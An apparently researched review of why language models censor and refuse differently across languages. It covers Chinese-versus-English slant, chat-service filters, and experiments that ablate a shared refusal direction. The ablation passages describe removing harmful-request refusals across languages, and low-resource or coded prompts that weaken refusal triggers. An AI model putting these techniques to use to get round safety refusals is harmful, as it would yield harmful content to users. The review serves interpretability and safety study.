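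The team compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people, who did not know which language each answer came from, judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Without a language effect, the figure would be about 50%. The models were from OpenAI and Anthropic and are now old. In *Model Audit*, the team put 828 questions about six countries to nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two from DeepSeek. All nine gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese. AI models judged these answers, and the team left out every question that a model refused in either language, so the comparison measures slant, not refusal.

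The pattern also appears outside China. The team asked about 37 countries in English and in each country's main language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than those in English. Countries with a free press showed little difference, which makes it less likely that the pattern arises because people write more favourably about their own country in their own language. But this is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ in other ways too. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs*, the researchers acknowledge that none of their studies could prove the claim alone.

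Still, several kinds of evidence make censored text a likely cause of part of the slant in Chinese. Yang and colleagues' finding that two non-Chinese models also steered more in Chinese fits this explanation. But censored text does not easily explain DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its English answers were already strongly pro-China, so its Chinese answers were judged more favourable than its English ones only 59% of the time. According to *Cross-Model Audit*, it was the most pro-China of the nine models in both languages. Censored text also does not explain why Chinese models refuse far more than American ones. Pan and Xu cite the small language gap in refusals as a sign that more than training data is involved.

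### Post-training that treats the languages differently

Frank's tests of downloaded models provide the clearest examples of refusals that depend on language. He counted these refusals on politically sensitive questions:

| Model | Refused in English (of 32) | Refused in Chinese (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1 | 0 | 3 or 4 |
| GLM-4 | 0 | 3 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 0 | 3 or 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0 | 2 |
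| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 (two models) | 0 | 0 |

Frank gives two different Chinese counts for GLM-Z1 and Phi-4, but on either count GLM-Z1 refused to discuss in Chinese subjects it had described accurately in English. Missing knowledge therefore cannot be the cause. A model that could not recall the facts in Chinese would be more likely to give a vague or invented answer than to refuse.

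Frank explains such cases by separating detection from routing. Detection means the model's activations encode that a subject is politically sensitive. Routing is the learned step that turns this information into a refusal, a steered answer or a plain one. On this account, post-training can teach a model to recognise a subject in both languages but respond differently in each.

Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, shows that a model can detect a sensitive question without refusing it. Its activations distinguished sensitive questions from neutral ones, but it refused none of the 16 sensitive questions in English and only about one in Chinese. A comparison of GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 also points to post-training. The two models come from the same company and share an architecture but had different post-training, and an automated judge found GLM-Z1's Chinese answers much more slanted than GLM-4's.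 If both were pretrained on the same text, that text cannot explain the difference.

Frank's comparison between languages has a flaw, though. The English questions were written at four levels of harshness, from neutral to provocative, while the Chinese ones were written only at the two harshest. If models refuse harsh questions more often, the refusal rate in Chinese will be higher even if language makes no difference.

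This flaw matters for some models but not others. GLM-Z1, GLM-4, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 refused none of the English questions, half of which were at the harsher levels, so harshness cannot explain their refusals in Chinese. Qwen3-8B refused four questions in each language. If its four English refusals were all among the 16 harsher questions, its refusal rates on comparable questions would be identical. Qwen2.5-7B might even have refused more often in English. The four models with a clear gap together refused only 11 to 13 of 64 Chinese questions, and the same few questions may account for most of those refusals.

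Frank trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell sensitive questions from neutral ones by the model's activations. Its success on those questions is weak evidence on its own, because with only 48 questions and thousands of numbers in each activation, a probe can separate almost any two groups. It separated them perfectly even when Frank shuffled the labels at random. Frank therefore trained the probe on five topics, such as Tibet and Xinjiang, and tested it on a sixth. Average accuracy was between 94% and 100% at the best layer of each of eight models, which is good evidence that they represent political sensitivity in general.

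Frank writes that changing the language changes the reply without changing detection, but he appears to have probed only English questions. Establishing his claim would require probing the Chinese questions too. GLM-Z1's behavior provides part of the missing evidence. It refused a few of the questions in Chinese and answered the rest, so it must have detected something that distinguished the ones it refused. It is still unknown whether this signal is equally strong in both languages.

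A model could refuse in only one language without having a separate policy for each. It might have a single rule that responds strongly to Chinese wording and weakly to English. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) provides some evidence that wording can matter in this way by tracing refusals through Qwen3-8B. Information about political sensitivity forms around layers 15 and 16. A component in layer 17 detects the sensitive word, and later components strengthen the push toward refusal. When Frank disabled the layer-17 component, five of the six later components he tested contributed less to refusal. The layer-17 component's own effect was only about 1% of the difference he measured, so many other parts of the model must be involved.

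In the same work, writing questions in a simple letter code made the sensitivity signal 66% weaker than in plain text, and models generally treated the coded text as a puzzle instead of refusing. This shows that a model can fail to apply a rule because the trigger is weak, rather than because it has learned an exception. It does not show that English weakens the signal, since a code is not a language and Qwen3-8B reads English well.

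Microsoft's Phi-4 refused as many Chinese questions as GLM-Z1 and no English ones, though Microsoft had no evident reason to train it to protect the Chinese government. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale in seven American models, which refused 17,685 times when the prompt was in Chinese and 8,741 times when it was in English with an instruction to reply in Chinese. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounted for nearly half of that difference, and sexual subjects drew the most refusals. General safety training may be less precise in Chinese, making models refuse harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

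Frank notes that Chinese-developed models refuse even plain questions about Tiananmen, while Phi-4 refuses only harshly worded ones. This is good reason to think the Chinese-developed models learned a political rule. But the Chinese-language questions included no plain ones, so they cannot show whether that rule is stricter in Chinese. Frank's results rule out ignorance as the cause of GLM-Z1's refusals and make post-training the most likely cause, but they do not establish that its developer intended the model to behave differently in the two languages.

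### Filters around the chat service

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) examined five online services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. In March 2025, they asked each 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and repeated every question five times. They also recorded the data passing between the service and the browser, which let them distinguish blocks by the service from refusals by the model.

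All five services blocked some questions before the model began to answer, and three also blocked questions after searching the web. All five also blocked some answers while the model was producing them or soon after. For example, when the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the model named Xi Jinping, but the service then replaced the answer with a content warning. A tester who saw only the final screen could easily have thought the model had refused.

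The number of questions that each service blocked at least once differed only a little between languages:

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified (of 80) | Traditional (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Together, the services blocked 36% of the English questions, 40% of the Simplified Chinese ones and 41% of the Traditional ones. Their filters were about equally strict in the two Chinese scripts, so they cannot explain differences between the scripts like those Ahmed and colleagues found.

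The language of the question changed which questions the services blocked more than how many they blocked. At the input stage, DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen each blocked exactly the same questions in both Chinese scripts, but largely different ones in English. Every question blocked at this stage contained a term or combination of terms that triggered the filter by itself. This suggests that the services keep lists of forbidden words and that the English lists are not translations of the Chinese ones. A filter can therefore reverse the usual language gap, as when Qwen blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually answered them in full in Chinese.

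The models behind the filters also censored some answers, though less consistently. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang had lost his post as foreign minister, one of its five answers called his removal a normal rotation of officials. The other four mentioned reports of an extramarital affair. When a model itself refused a question at least once, it did so in about three of five attempts on average, while input filters that blocked a question nearly always blocked it all five times.

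A company's filters run on its own servers, so they cannot explain why answers differ by language when a model is run from downloaded weights. Any refusal or slant must come from the weights or from instructions the tester adds. Frank saw GLM-Z1 refuse under these conditions, and Yang and colleagues found steering in Chinese. Ko points out that DeepSeek R1's censorship also appears in smaller models trained to imitate it. Those models could learn the censorship from R1's replies, but they would not inherit the filter on DeepSeek's website.

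A filter that only blocks text also cannot produce a slanted answer, but a service can add slant in other ways, such as through hidden instructions or web search. NewsGuard, which tracks online misinformation, tested 11 chatbots, most of them Western, on ten false claims that favoured China. It attributes their worse results in Mandarin partly to the Mandarin websites they rely on. Someone testing the model weights without a search tool would not see this effect.

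### Comparing models before and after post-training

Testing a model's weights directly excludes the effect of filters, but it does not show whether the language gap comes from pretraining text or post-training. Researchers can separate the two by comparing a base model with the chat model made from it. If the gap appears only in the chat model, post-training must have added it.

Bladon and Bent (2026) made this comparison in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* for seven pairs of models, four of them from Chinese developers. They described conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military plane, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. Each conflict also appeared with the countries' roles swapped, so that a model that always sided with the defender would not seem biased toward one country.

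The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had no significant preference for or against China, but the chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Both versions learned from the same text, so post-training must have produced nearly all of that preference, or at least made the model express it. The other three Chinese chat models were near neutral or somewhat against China.

The effect of language was much less clear. Asking in Chinese moved five of the seven chat models toward China, but it also moved all seven base models slightly in that direction. The average shift was a little larger in the chat models, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66). Post-training made Qwen's chat model favour China, but less strongly in Chinese (odds of about 7 to 1) than in English (18 to 1).

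The training-data explanation predicts the small shift in the base models, but two problems weaken this evidence. The base version of Mistral almost never chose either country, so its result means little. Bladon and Bent also had Claude translate the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, which may itself have prompted answers more favourable to China. A model's choice between two countries also doesn't measure censorship, since a model could side with China in every imagined dispute and still describe the 1989 killings accurately.

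In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5's base model to reproduce the chat model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looked for subjects on which the two still differed. They differed most on politically sensitive subjects about China, while a pair of Llama 2 models showed no such pattern. This suggests that post-training changed how Qwen handles these subjects in particular. However, the same subjects ranked in the top 5% for a DeepSeek base model, so some of the sensitivity may arise before post-training. The experiment did not compare languages.

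The evidence distinguishes filters well from the other two explanations, because researchers can run the weights themselves without the filter. Refusals that appear in only one language, like GLM-Z1's, most likely come from post-training. Steered answers probably come from both censored training text and post-training, since American models also slant their answers in Chinese, but Chinese-developed models usually do so more. How much each contributes is unknown, but researchers could find out by asking the base and chat versions of several Chinese models about the same censored subjects in both languages.

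The effect of ablation depends on why the answer changes with the language. If post-training taught a model to withhold facts it had already learned, removing the signal that triggers the refusal could allow it to state them. But if the model learned the government's account from thousands of Chinese articles, it may repeat that account even after the refusal is removed.

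## Is the refusal direction for harmful requests the same in every language?

The refusal direction for harmful requests is nearly the same in English, Chinese and many other widely used languages. Ablating the direction computed in one of these languages usually stops models from refusing in the others too. However, models tend to separate harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly in languages other than English.

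### The PolyRefuse experiments

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) carried out the main experiments in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They used Google Translate to translate Arditi and colleagues' English prompts into 13 more languages, including Chinese, German, Thai and Yoruba, and named the dataset PolyRefuse. Each prompt has the same content in all 14 languages, so its subject cannot explain any difference between languages.

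Poor translation could still explain the result. To check, the group translated the prompts back into English and scored how closely their meaning matched the originals. The scores were between 82 and 91 out of 100 for ten languages and 72 for Yoruba. The published scores do not cover Chinese or Japanese.

To select a direction in each language, the researchers needed a way to recognise refusals in that language. They asked each model harmful and harmless questions and noted which first words were typical of its replies to the harmful ones. In English the main one was "I", as in "I cannot", and in Chinese it was 我, which also means "I". If p is the probability that a reply begins with one of these words, the refusal score is

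log p − log(1 − p)

The score is positive when such a word is more likely than not. In each language, the group discarded harmful prompts with a negative score so that the averages would reflect refusal. They then drew 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts at random and found a direction much as Arditi and colleagues had, by choosing the candidate whose removal lowered the refusal score most.

The first word of a reply is a crude sign of refusal, since a helpful reply can also begin with "I". For the final results, the group therefore gave the models 572 harmful test prompts in each language, translated the replies into English, and used a classifier called WildGuard to label each one as a refusal or not.

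The models came from four families: Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 2, and the Chinese-developed Qwen2.5 and Yi. Before any ablation, three of them complied with these shares of the harmful prompts:

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
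| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

A language is safety-aligned for a given model if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Yoruba clearly does not qualify for Qwen or Llama. Wang and colleagues applied the standard loosely to the other languages, counting Chinese and Thai as safety-aligned even though Qwen2.5-7B answered 15% of the harmful prompts in Chinese and 21% in Thai.

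Ablating the English direction greatly increased compliance in all the safety-aligned languages for every model, including Qwen2.5 and Yi. Even in Yoruba, Gemma's compliance rose from 57% to 87%.

Damage from ablation alone does not explain why the models complied. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the English direction cut refusals from 99% to 2%, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. The group also ablated two other difference-in-means vectors from the same model. Ablating one left refusals at 100%, while ablating the other reduced them to 55% but also lowered the model's score on a science test from 52.4 to 32.8.

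Refusal directions computed from languages other than English also transfer. Wang and colleagues tested this because English might have been a special case, since models learn from more English text than any other and developers do much of their safety training in English. They computed directions from Chinese, German and Thai prompts and ablated each one in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each ablation raised compliance to near or above 90% in the other safety-aligned languages. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well.

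Even when a model complies in every language, its replies can differ. Gemma refused in every language to write a social media campaign ridiculing overweight people, and complied in every language after the researchers ablated the English refusal direction. But its German reply began by warning that such a campaign could cause trouble, and its first idea was about health risks. WildGuard's compliance rate measures only whether a model refused, so it can miss differences like this between languages.

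The group also did the reverse, adding the English, German or Thai direction to the activations. Ivanova (2026), who repeated parts of the study with other languages, reports in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that this reduced compliance to near zero in most of the 14 languages, though compliance stayed higher in Yoruba. A direction from one language can therefore produce refusals in another as well as remove them. But low compliance with harmful prompts does not show that the model has become better at judging harm, because Arditi and colleagues' models refused harmless requests after the same operation.

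Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested English and Chinese in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that starts with a masked reply and fills in the words over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Its training data was mostly English, Chinese and computer code. The researchers computed one refusal direction from English prompts and another from Chinese translations, then tested each in the other language on 100 harmful requests. In both tests, refusals fell from at least 86% to at most 3%. They counted refusals by searching for English phrases only, so their second measure, a safety classifier, is more reliable for Chinese replies. The classifier rated at least 99% of replies as safe before ablation. Afterwards it rated 31% as safe with the English direction and 9% with the Chinese one.

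### How close to parallel the directions must be

A refusal direction found in one language transfers easily to another if it is nearly parallel to the refusal direction in that language. For example, suppose that in two dimensions the average English harmful prompt differs from the average English harmless one by (2, 0), and the Chinese difference is (1.5, 0.2). The Chinese difference has length √(1.5² + 0.2²) = 1.51, so the cosine of the angle between the two is 1.5 / 1.51 = 0.99, which means they are nearly parallel.

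The English direction, scaled to length one, is (1, 0). Ablating it sets the first number of every activation to zero. The Chinese difference becomes (0, 0.2), which is 13% of its original length (0.2 / 1.51). Ablating the English direction therefore removes most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in Chinese, even though no Chinese prompts were used to compute that direction.

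Now suppose the Chinese difference is (0.3, 1.5), which has a length of 1.53 and a cosine of 0.20 with the English difference. Ablating the English direction leaves (0, 1.5), which has 98% of the original length. A model that relied on this difference to refuse in Chinese would probably keep refusing.

The same calculation works in any number of dimensions. Let d be the Chinese difference, r the English direction with length one, and cos the cosine of the angle between them. The part of d along r has length |d| × cos. By Pythagoras' theorem, the part that remains after ablation has a squared length of

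|d|² − |d|² cos² = |d|² (1 − cos²)

Taking the square root and dividing by |d| gives the remaining share:

remaining share = √(1 − cos²)

The share falls slowly until the directions are almost parallel:

| Cosine | Share of the difference that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 98% |
| 0.50 | 87% |
| 0.70 | 71% |
| 0.90 | 44% |
| 0.95 | 31% |
| 0.99 | 14% |

The cosine between two languages' refusal directions can be well above chance and still be too low for ablation to remove much. In 3,600 dimensions, about the size of the activations in a seven-billion-parameter model, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.20 would be strong evidence that the two languages share something, but ablating one language's direction would leave nearly all of the other's intact.

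Wang and colleagues compared each language's refusal direction with the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts in every other language. The cosine similarities were high and peaked around the layers where they had extracted the directions. They also projected the activations onto two dimensions, where the directions look roughly parallel. The cosine similarities are better evidence, because directions that point different ways in thousands of dimensions can look parallel in two.

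Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, compared refusal directions in a middle layer of Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. The average cosine was 0.90 between English and five Indian languages, and 0.95 among the Indian languages. However, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found cosines mostly near zero between English and four African languages. Ivanova found a direction close to the English one in Belarusian but not in Bashkir, Tajik or Yoruba.

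By the rule above, ablating a direction with a cosine of 0.90 would leave 44% of the difference, which seems too much for refusals to collapse. They could still collapse, because a model may not use all of the difference to refuse. Some of what remains could reflect how harmful prompts are worded in one language, for example. Refusals can also survive when little of the difference remains, since Wollschläger and colleagues found that directions at right angles to each other can each control refusal. A high cosine can therefore suggest that a direction will transfer, but confirming this requires ablating it and reading the replies.

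### Why models still refuse less outside English

If Chinese and English share a refusal direction, it may seem odd that Qwen2.5-7B answers more harmful requests in Chinese. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the two groups of prompts, harmful and harmless, are harder to tell apart in Chinese. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares how close a point is to its own group and to the other group. If *a* is a point's average distance from the rest of its own group and *b* its average distance from the other group, its score is

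(b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score of the whole set is the average over all points. It approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and 0 when they overlap. For example, a point at an average distance of 3 from its own group and 5 from the other scores 0.4. If the distance from its own group rises to 4, it scores 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's scores were about this far apart, at 0.39 in English and 0.20 in Chinese:

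| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Refusal directions can be parallel across languages even where the two groups of prompts are poorly separated. A refusal direction connects the averages of the two groups. It doesn't show how widely the prompts in each group are scattered, and once researchers scale it to length one, it no longer shows how far apart the averages were.

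In the two-dimensional example, suppose harmless prompts average (0, 0) in both languages and the model refuses whenever an activation extends more than 1 along the English direction. Harmful prompts average 2 along this direction in English and 1.5 in Chinese. If individual prompts vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2% of the harmful English prompts and 16% of the harmful Chinese ones fall below the threshold, and the model answers them. Ablating the direction sets every activation to zero along it, so the model then answers every prompt in both languages.

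Several findings support this. Kompella and Mahajan found that the difference between harmful and harmless prompts had a length of 37.4 in English and only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, even though the directions were nearly parallel. In Wang and colleagues' models, the harmful prompts that were answered lay between the refused prompts and the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues also computed the average difference between answered and refused harmful prompts. When they added it to Chinese prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had refused, the model answered 27% of them, and when they subtracted it from prompts the model had answered, the model answered only 21%.

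Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They computed one refusal direction from ten languages with plenty of training data, including English and Chinese, and measured how far the models' activations extended along it for prompts in the other languages. Activations usually extended further for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, even in languages where the models seldom refused. But they extended less far than for harmful prompts in the original ten languages, and the researchers had to add more of the direction to make the models refuse. These results fit the idea that the languages share a refusal direction, but fewer harmful prompts reach the threshold for refusal in some of them.

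However, silhouette scores alone do not explain how often a model refuses. Yoruba had a higher score than Chinese in both Qwen and Llama, yet these models answered most harmful prompts in Yoruba and few in Chinese. Llama also answered 29% of harmful prompts in Korean, where its score was 0.25, but only 3.5% in German, where it was 0.22. The score uses distances in every dimension, so two groups can be far apart in dimensions unrelated to refusal. Aziz and colleagues also measured how far harmful prompts extend along the refusal direction, which is probably a better guide.

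A model can also recognise harm in the same way in two languages but respond to it differently. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan compared the direction that distinguished harmful prompts with the change in activations when the model refused. The two were almost perpendicular at every layer, so the high cosines between languages measure how similarly the model recognises harm, not how similarly it produces a refusal.

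Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its specialised subnetworks, or experts. For each language, the researchers listed the ten experts whose use was most closely related to harm. English shared five to seven of these experts with each Indian language in a middle layer, but at most two in the last layer. Adding the direction for harm at an earlier layer, at every step of generating the reply, made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, compared with 4% of harmless requests. This shared direction can therefore cause refusals in several languages, even though later processing differs between them.

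### Shared concepts in multilingual models

A shared refusal direction fits earlier evidence that models represent the same concept similarly in different languages. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) uses activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. The researchers averaged a concept's activations over several languages and inserted the average into a translation prompt. The model could still name the concept in the target language, and did so better than with activations from a single language. If the model represented the concept separately in each language, averaging should have made it worse at naming the concept.

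*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that models also use common internal features for grammatical concepts, such as singular and plural, in very different languages, and that changing these features alters what a model writes in several of them. Refusing a request is more complex than marking a plural, but in both cases researchers could change a model's behaviour in many languages by changing one shared part of its activations.

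Researchers disagree about whether this shared space is neutral between languages or biased toward the one that dominates the training data. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), interventions on a model's activations worked better when they were derived from English text, even if the model was writing in another language. If the space were neutral, interventions derived from any language should have worked equally well.

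Wang and colleagues considered whether models represent refusal in a universal space or in one that leans toward English, and they take the success of the Chinese, German and Thai directions as evidence for a universal space. Their experiment does not rule out the other possibility. If a model converts Chinese prompts into a mostly English representation before it decides whether to refuse, a direction computed from Chinese prompts will largely be the English one, so it will also work in English.

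The dominant language may also differ between models. When Shnaidman and colleagues converted LLaDA-8B's middle-layer activations into words, they found many Chinese words for both English and Chinese prompts. Kompella and Mahajan found English words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful" when Sarvam-30B processed prompts in Indian languages. Refusal directions transferred well between English and Chinese in LLaDA, so transfer does not require English to be the dominant language inside the model.

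Even a shared space can carry traces of particular languages. *Double Trouble* (2026) trained small sets of models on English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, and compared them with models trained only on English. It measured where 1,000 English concepts, such as "wedding dress", fell along 50 contrasts in meaning. In all 32 comparisons, learning a second language moved the English concepts more than they ordinarily vary between English-only models, even after the models' representations were aligned with each other.

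Refusal directions may also differ slightly in this way. Aziz and colleagues found that their direction from ten languages suppressed refusals more than the English direction did in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, and about as much in Llama 3.1 8B. This may be because the English direction includes something specific to English that averaging removes. But the pooled direction also came from many more prompts, which would make it more accurate even if all ten languages had exactly the same direction.

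Much of the evidence for shared concepts comes from simple tasks. *When Meanings Meet* (2026), which tracks how shared concept spaces develop during training, cautions that these spaces may behave differently in open-ended writing than in translating single words. The refusal experiments test whole replies, so they provide some of the missing evidence.

### From harmful requests to political questions

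PolyRefuse contains harmful requests, not questions about subjects the Chinese government restricts. Even when a prompt mentions a politician, such as one asking for a defamatory article about a US president, it tests whether the model will help harm someone. The results for the Chinese-developed models Qwen2.5 and Yi therefore concern the same kind of refusal as those for Llama and Gemma.

Developers have good reason to make a model refuse to help with fraud in every language. Political refusals can be much less consistent across languages. GLM-Z1, for example, refused some political questions in Chinese and none in English. A model could therefore use the same refusal direction for harmful requests in every language and still have a political refusal direction that varies with the language.

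The harmful-request direction may also be a poor substitute for the political one, even within a single language. In GLM-4, Frank found a cosine between the two of 0.93 with narrow topics and 0.16 with broader ones. By the rule above, ablating the harmful-request direction would leave 37% of the political difference in the first case and 99% in the second. Transfer between languages for harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that political refusals would disappear.

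Wang and colleagues' procedure might not work for political questions without changes, because it discards prompts that the model does not tend to refuse. That step could leave few or no English political questions from which to compute a refusal direction for GLM-Z1.

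## When does a language fail as a source for the direction?

A language tends to be a poor source when the model seldom refuses harmful requests in it. A direction from English can still remove refusals in such a language, but a direction from that language often removes few refusals in other languages. Wang and colleagues found that their Yoruba direction transferred poorly, though it did better in Gemma 2 9B, which refused more often in Yoruba than their other models did. Ivanova tested three more languages because Yoruba could be an exception.

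### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova repeated Wang and colleagues' procedure on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, using Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language from the Russian region of Bashkortostan, and Tajik is close to Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet. Ivanova translated the prompts with Google's software and used knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian to check the translations. This check was weakest for Bashkir.

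The table gives the share of 572 harmful requests that the model answered in each language, first without ablation and then after ablating a direction from each source language:

| Source of the direction | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before ablation) | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
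| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |

Ablating the English direction removed nearly all refusals in Belarusian, and the share of Belarusian replies that were actually harmful, rather than empty, rose from 16% to 91%. Ablating the Belarusian direction worked almost as well on English. Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance in English to only 33%, and ablating the Bashkir direction barely changed it.

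### Correcting for the ceiling

The raw rates are misleading for Bashkir and Tajik. The model answered 92% of the Tajik requests both before and after ablation of the Tajik direction. Ablating the English direction raised that rate by seven percentage points, out of a possible eight.

Ivanova corrects for this with the normalised effect, the share of the remaining room for compliance that ablation closes:

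(after − before) / (1 − before)

For the English direction tested in Tajik, this gives

(0.991 − 0.920) / (1 − 0.920) = 0.071 / 0.080 = 0.89

The English direction therefore closed 89% of the room. For the Tajik direction tested in Belarusian, the result is

(0.719 − 0.247) / (1 − 0.247) = 0.472 / 0.753 = 0.63

The same calculation for all 16 pairs gives:

| Source of the direction | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
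|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |

A negative value means that the model refused more after ablation. The value can fall below −1 because the formula divides by the share of requests the model refused before ablation, which is small in Bashkir. The model had refused only about 69 of the 572 Bashkir requests, and it refused about 90 more after ablation of the Bashkir direction.

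Dividing by such a small possible increase in compliance also magnifies small differences. The Belarusian direction's effect of 0.13 in Bashkir comes from about nine extra answers, and the 95% confidence interval for compliance after ablation, 86.9% to 92.1%, includes the original rate. But the small possible increase does not explain why the Tajik direction had no effect in Tajik, because the English direction eliminated about 41 of the model's roughly 46 original refusals in that language.

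### Do the weak directions fail everywhere?

The Tajik direction raised the number of Belarusian requests the model answered from about 141 to 411, which contradicts Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably change refusal in any of the languages tested. This was 63% of the possible increase. The Belarusian direction achieved 56% of the possible increase in Tajik, and Ivanova counts Belarusian as a source that transfers well.

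The Tajik direction's effect in English was smaller but still far beyond chance. It raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% (confidence interval 29.6% to 37.2%), so the direction appears to transfer partially. The Bashkir direction had a modest effect in Belarusian, where it produced about a quarter of the possible increase in compliance, and no effect in English.

Some of these increases may have little to do with refusal, because ablating an unsuitable vector can reduce refusals while damaging the model, as it did in Wang and colleagues' test on Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating comparable random directions in Qwen2.5-14B would show how much of the Tajik direction's effect was specific to that direction.

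Both weak directions had more effect in Belarusian than in English, possibly because harmful requests in Belarusian only just reach the threshold for refusal. Removing a small part of the signal could then bring many of them below the threshold while leaving most English requests well above it. The normalised effect does not correct for this difference, because it treats every refusal as equally easy to remove.

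### Why a language can be a poor source

Difference-in-means produces candidate vectors even if the model never refuses. Choosing among them depends on refusals in the source language, and Wang and colleagues used only 32 harmful prompts for this step. At Tajik's 8% refusal rate, the model would refuse only two or three of those prompts, so the choice would depend mostly on small changes in the probability of a refusal.

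The averages may also be imprecise. The dataset has 260 harmful training prompts in each language. If the model refuses only 8% of them, Wang and colleagues' filter, which removes the prompts the model answers, leaves about 21, far fewer than the usual 128. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so it would be about 2.5 times as large with 21 as with 128. Keeping the answered prompts would reduce this error, but the difference between the averages would then mostly separate harmful subjects from harmless ones. It might have little to do with refusing, because the model answers most prompts of both kinds.

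The model may not recognise harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova found that its activations separated harmful from harmless prompts much less clearly in these languages, with silhouette scores of 0.05 and 0.07, compared with 0.17 in Belarusian and 0.36 in English. But Aziz and colleagues found that models can recognise harm even in languages where they refuse less often. Their three models refused 88% of harmful requests in ten languages with plenty of training data, but only 44% in six languages with little, such as Amharic and Khmer. Yet in most of the 23 languages tested, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher along their shared direction than a harmless one more than 85% of the time.

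Aziz and colleagues also tested whether it is better to use a few examples from a low-resource language to compute a new direction or to adjust the threshold on the shared one. Adjusting the threshold usually identified harmful prompts more accurately. New directions improved when computed from more examples, which suggests that some of their weakness comes from poor estimates and not from a missing signal.

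A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, though. In Amharic, Qwen2.5-7B refused only 4% of harmful requests, although a classifier trained on its activations correctly marked 84% as harmful. When the researchers added the shared direction to the activations for those requests, the model still answered most of them. A direction computed in such a language could capture harmfulness well but have little effect on refusal.

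Ivanova got stronger results by adding the English direction, which cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Qwen2.5-14B can therefore refuse in both languages when the English direction is added, even though prompts in those languages rarely move its activations far enough along that direction on their own.

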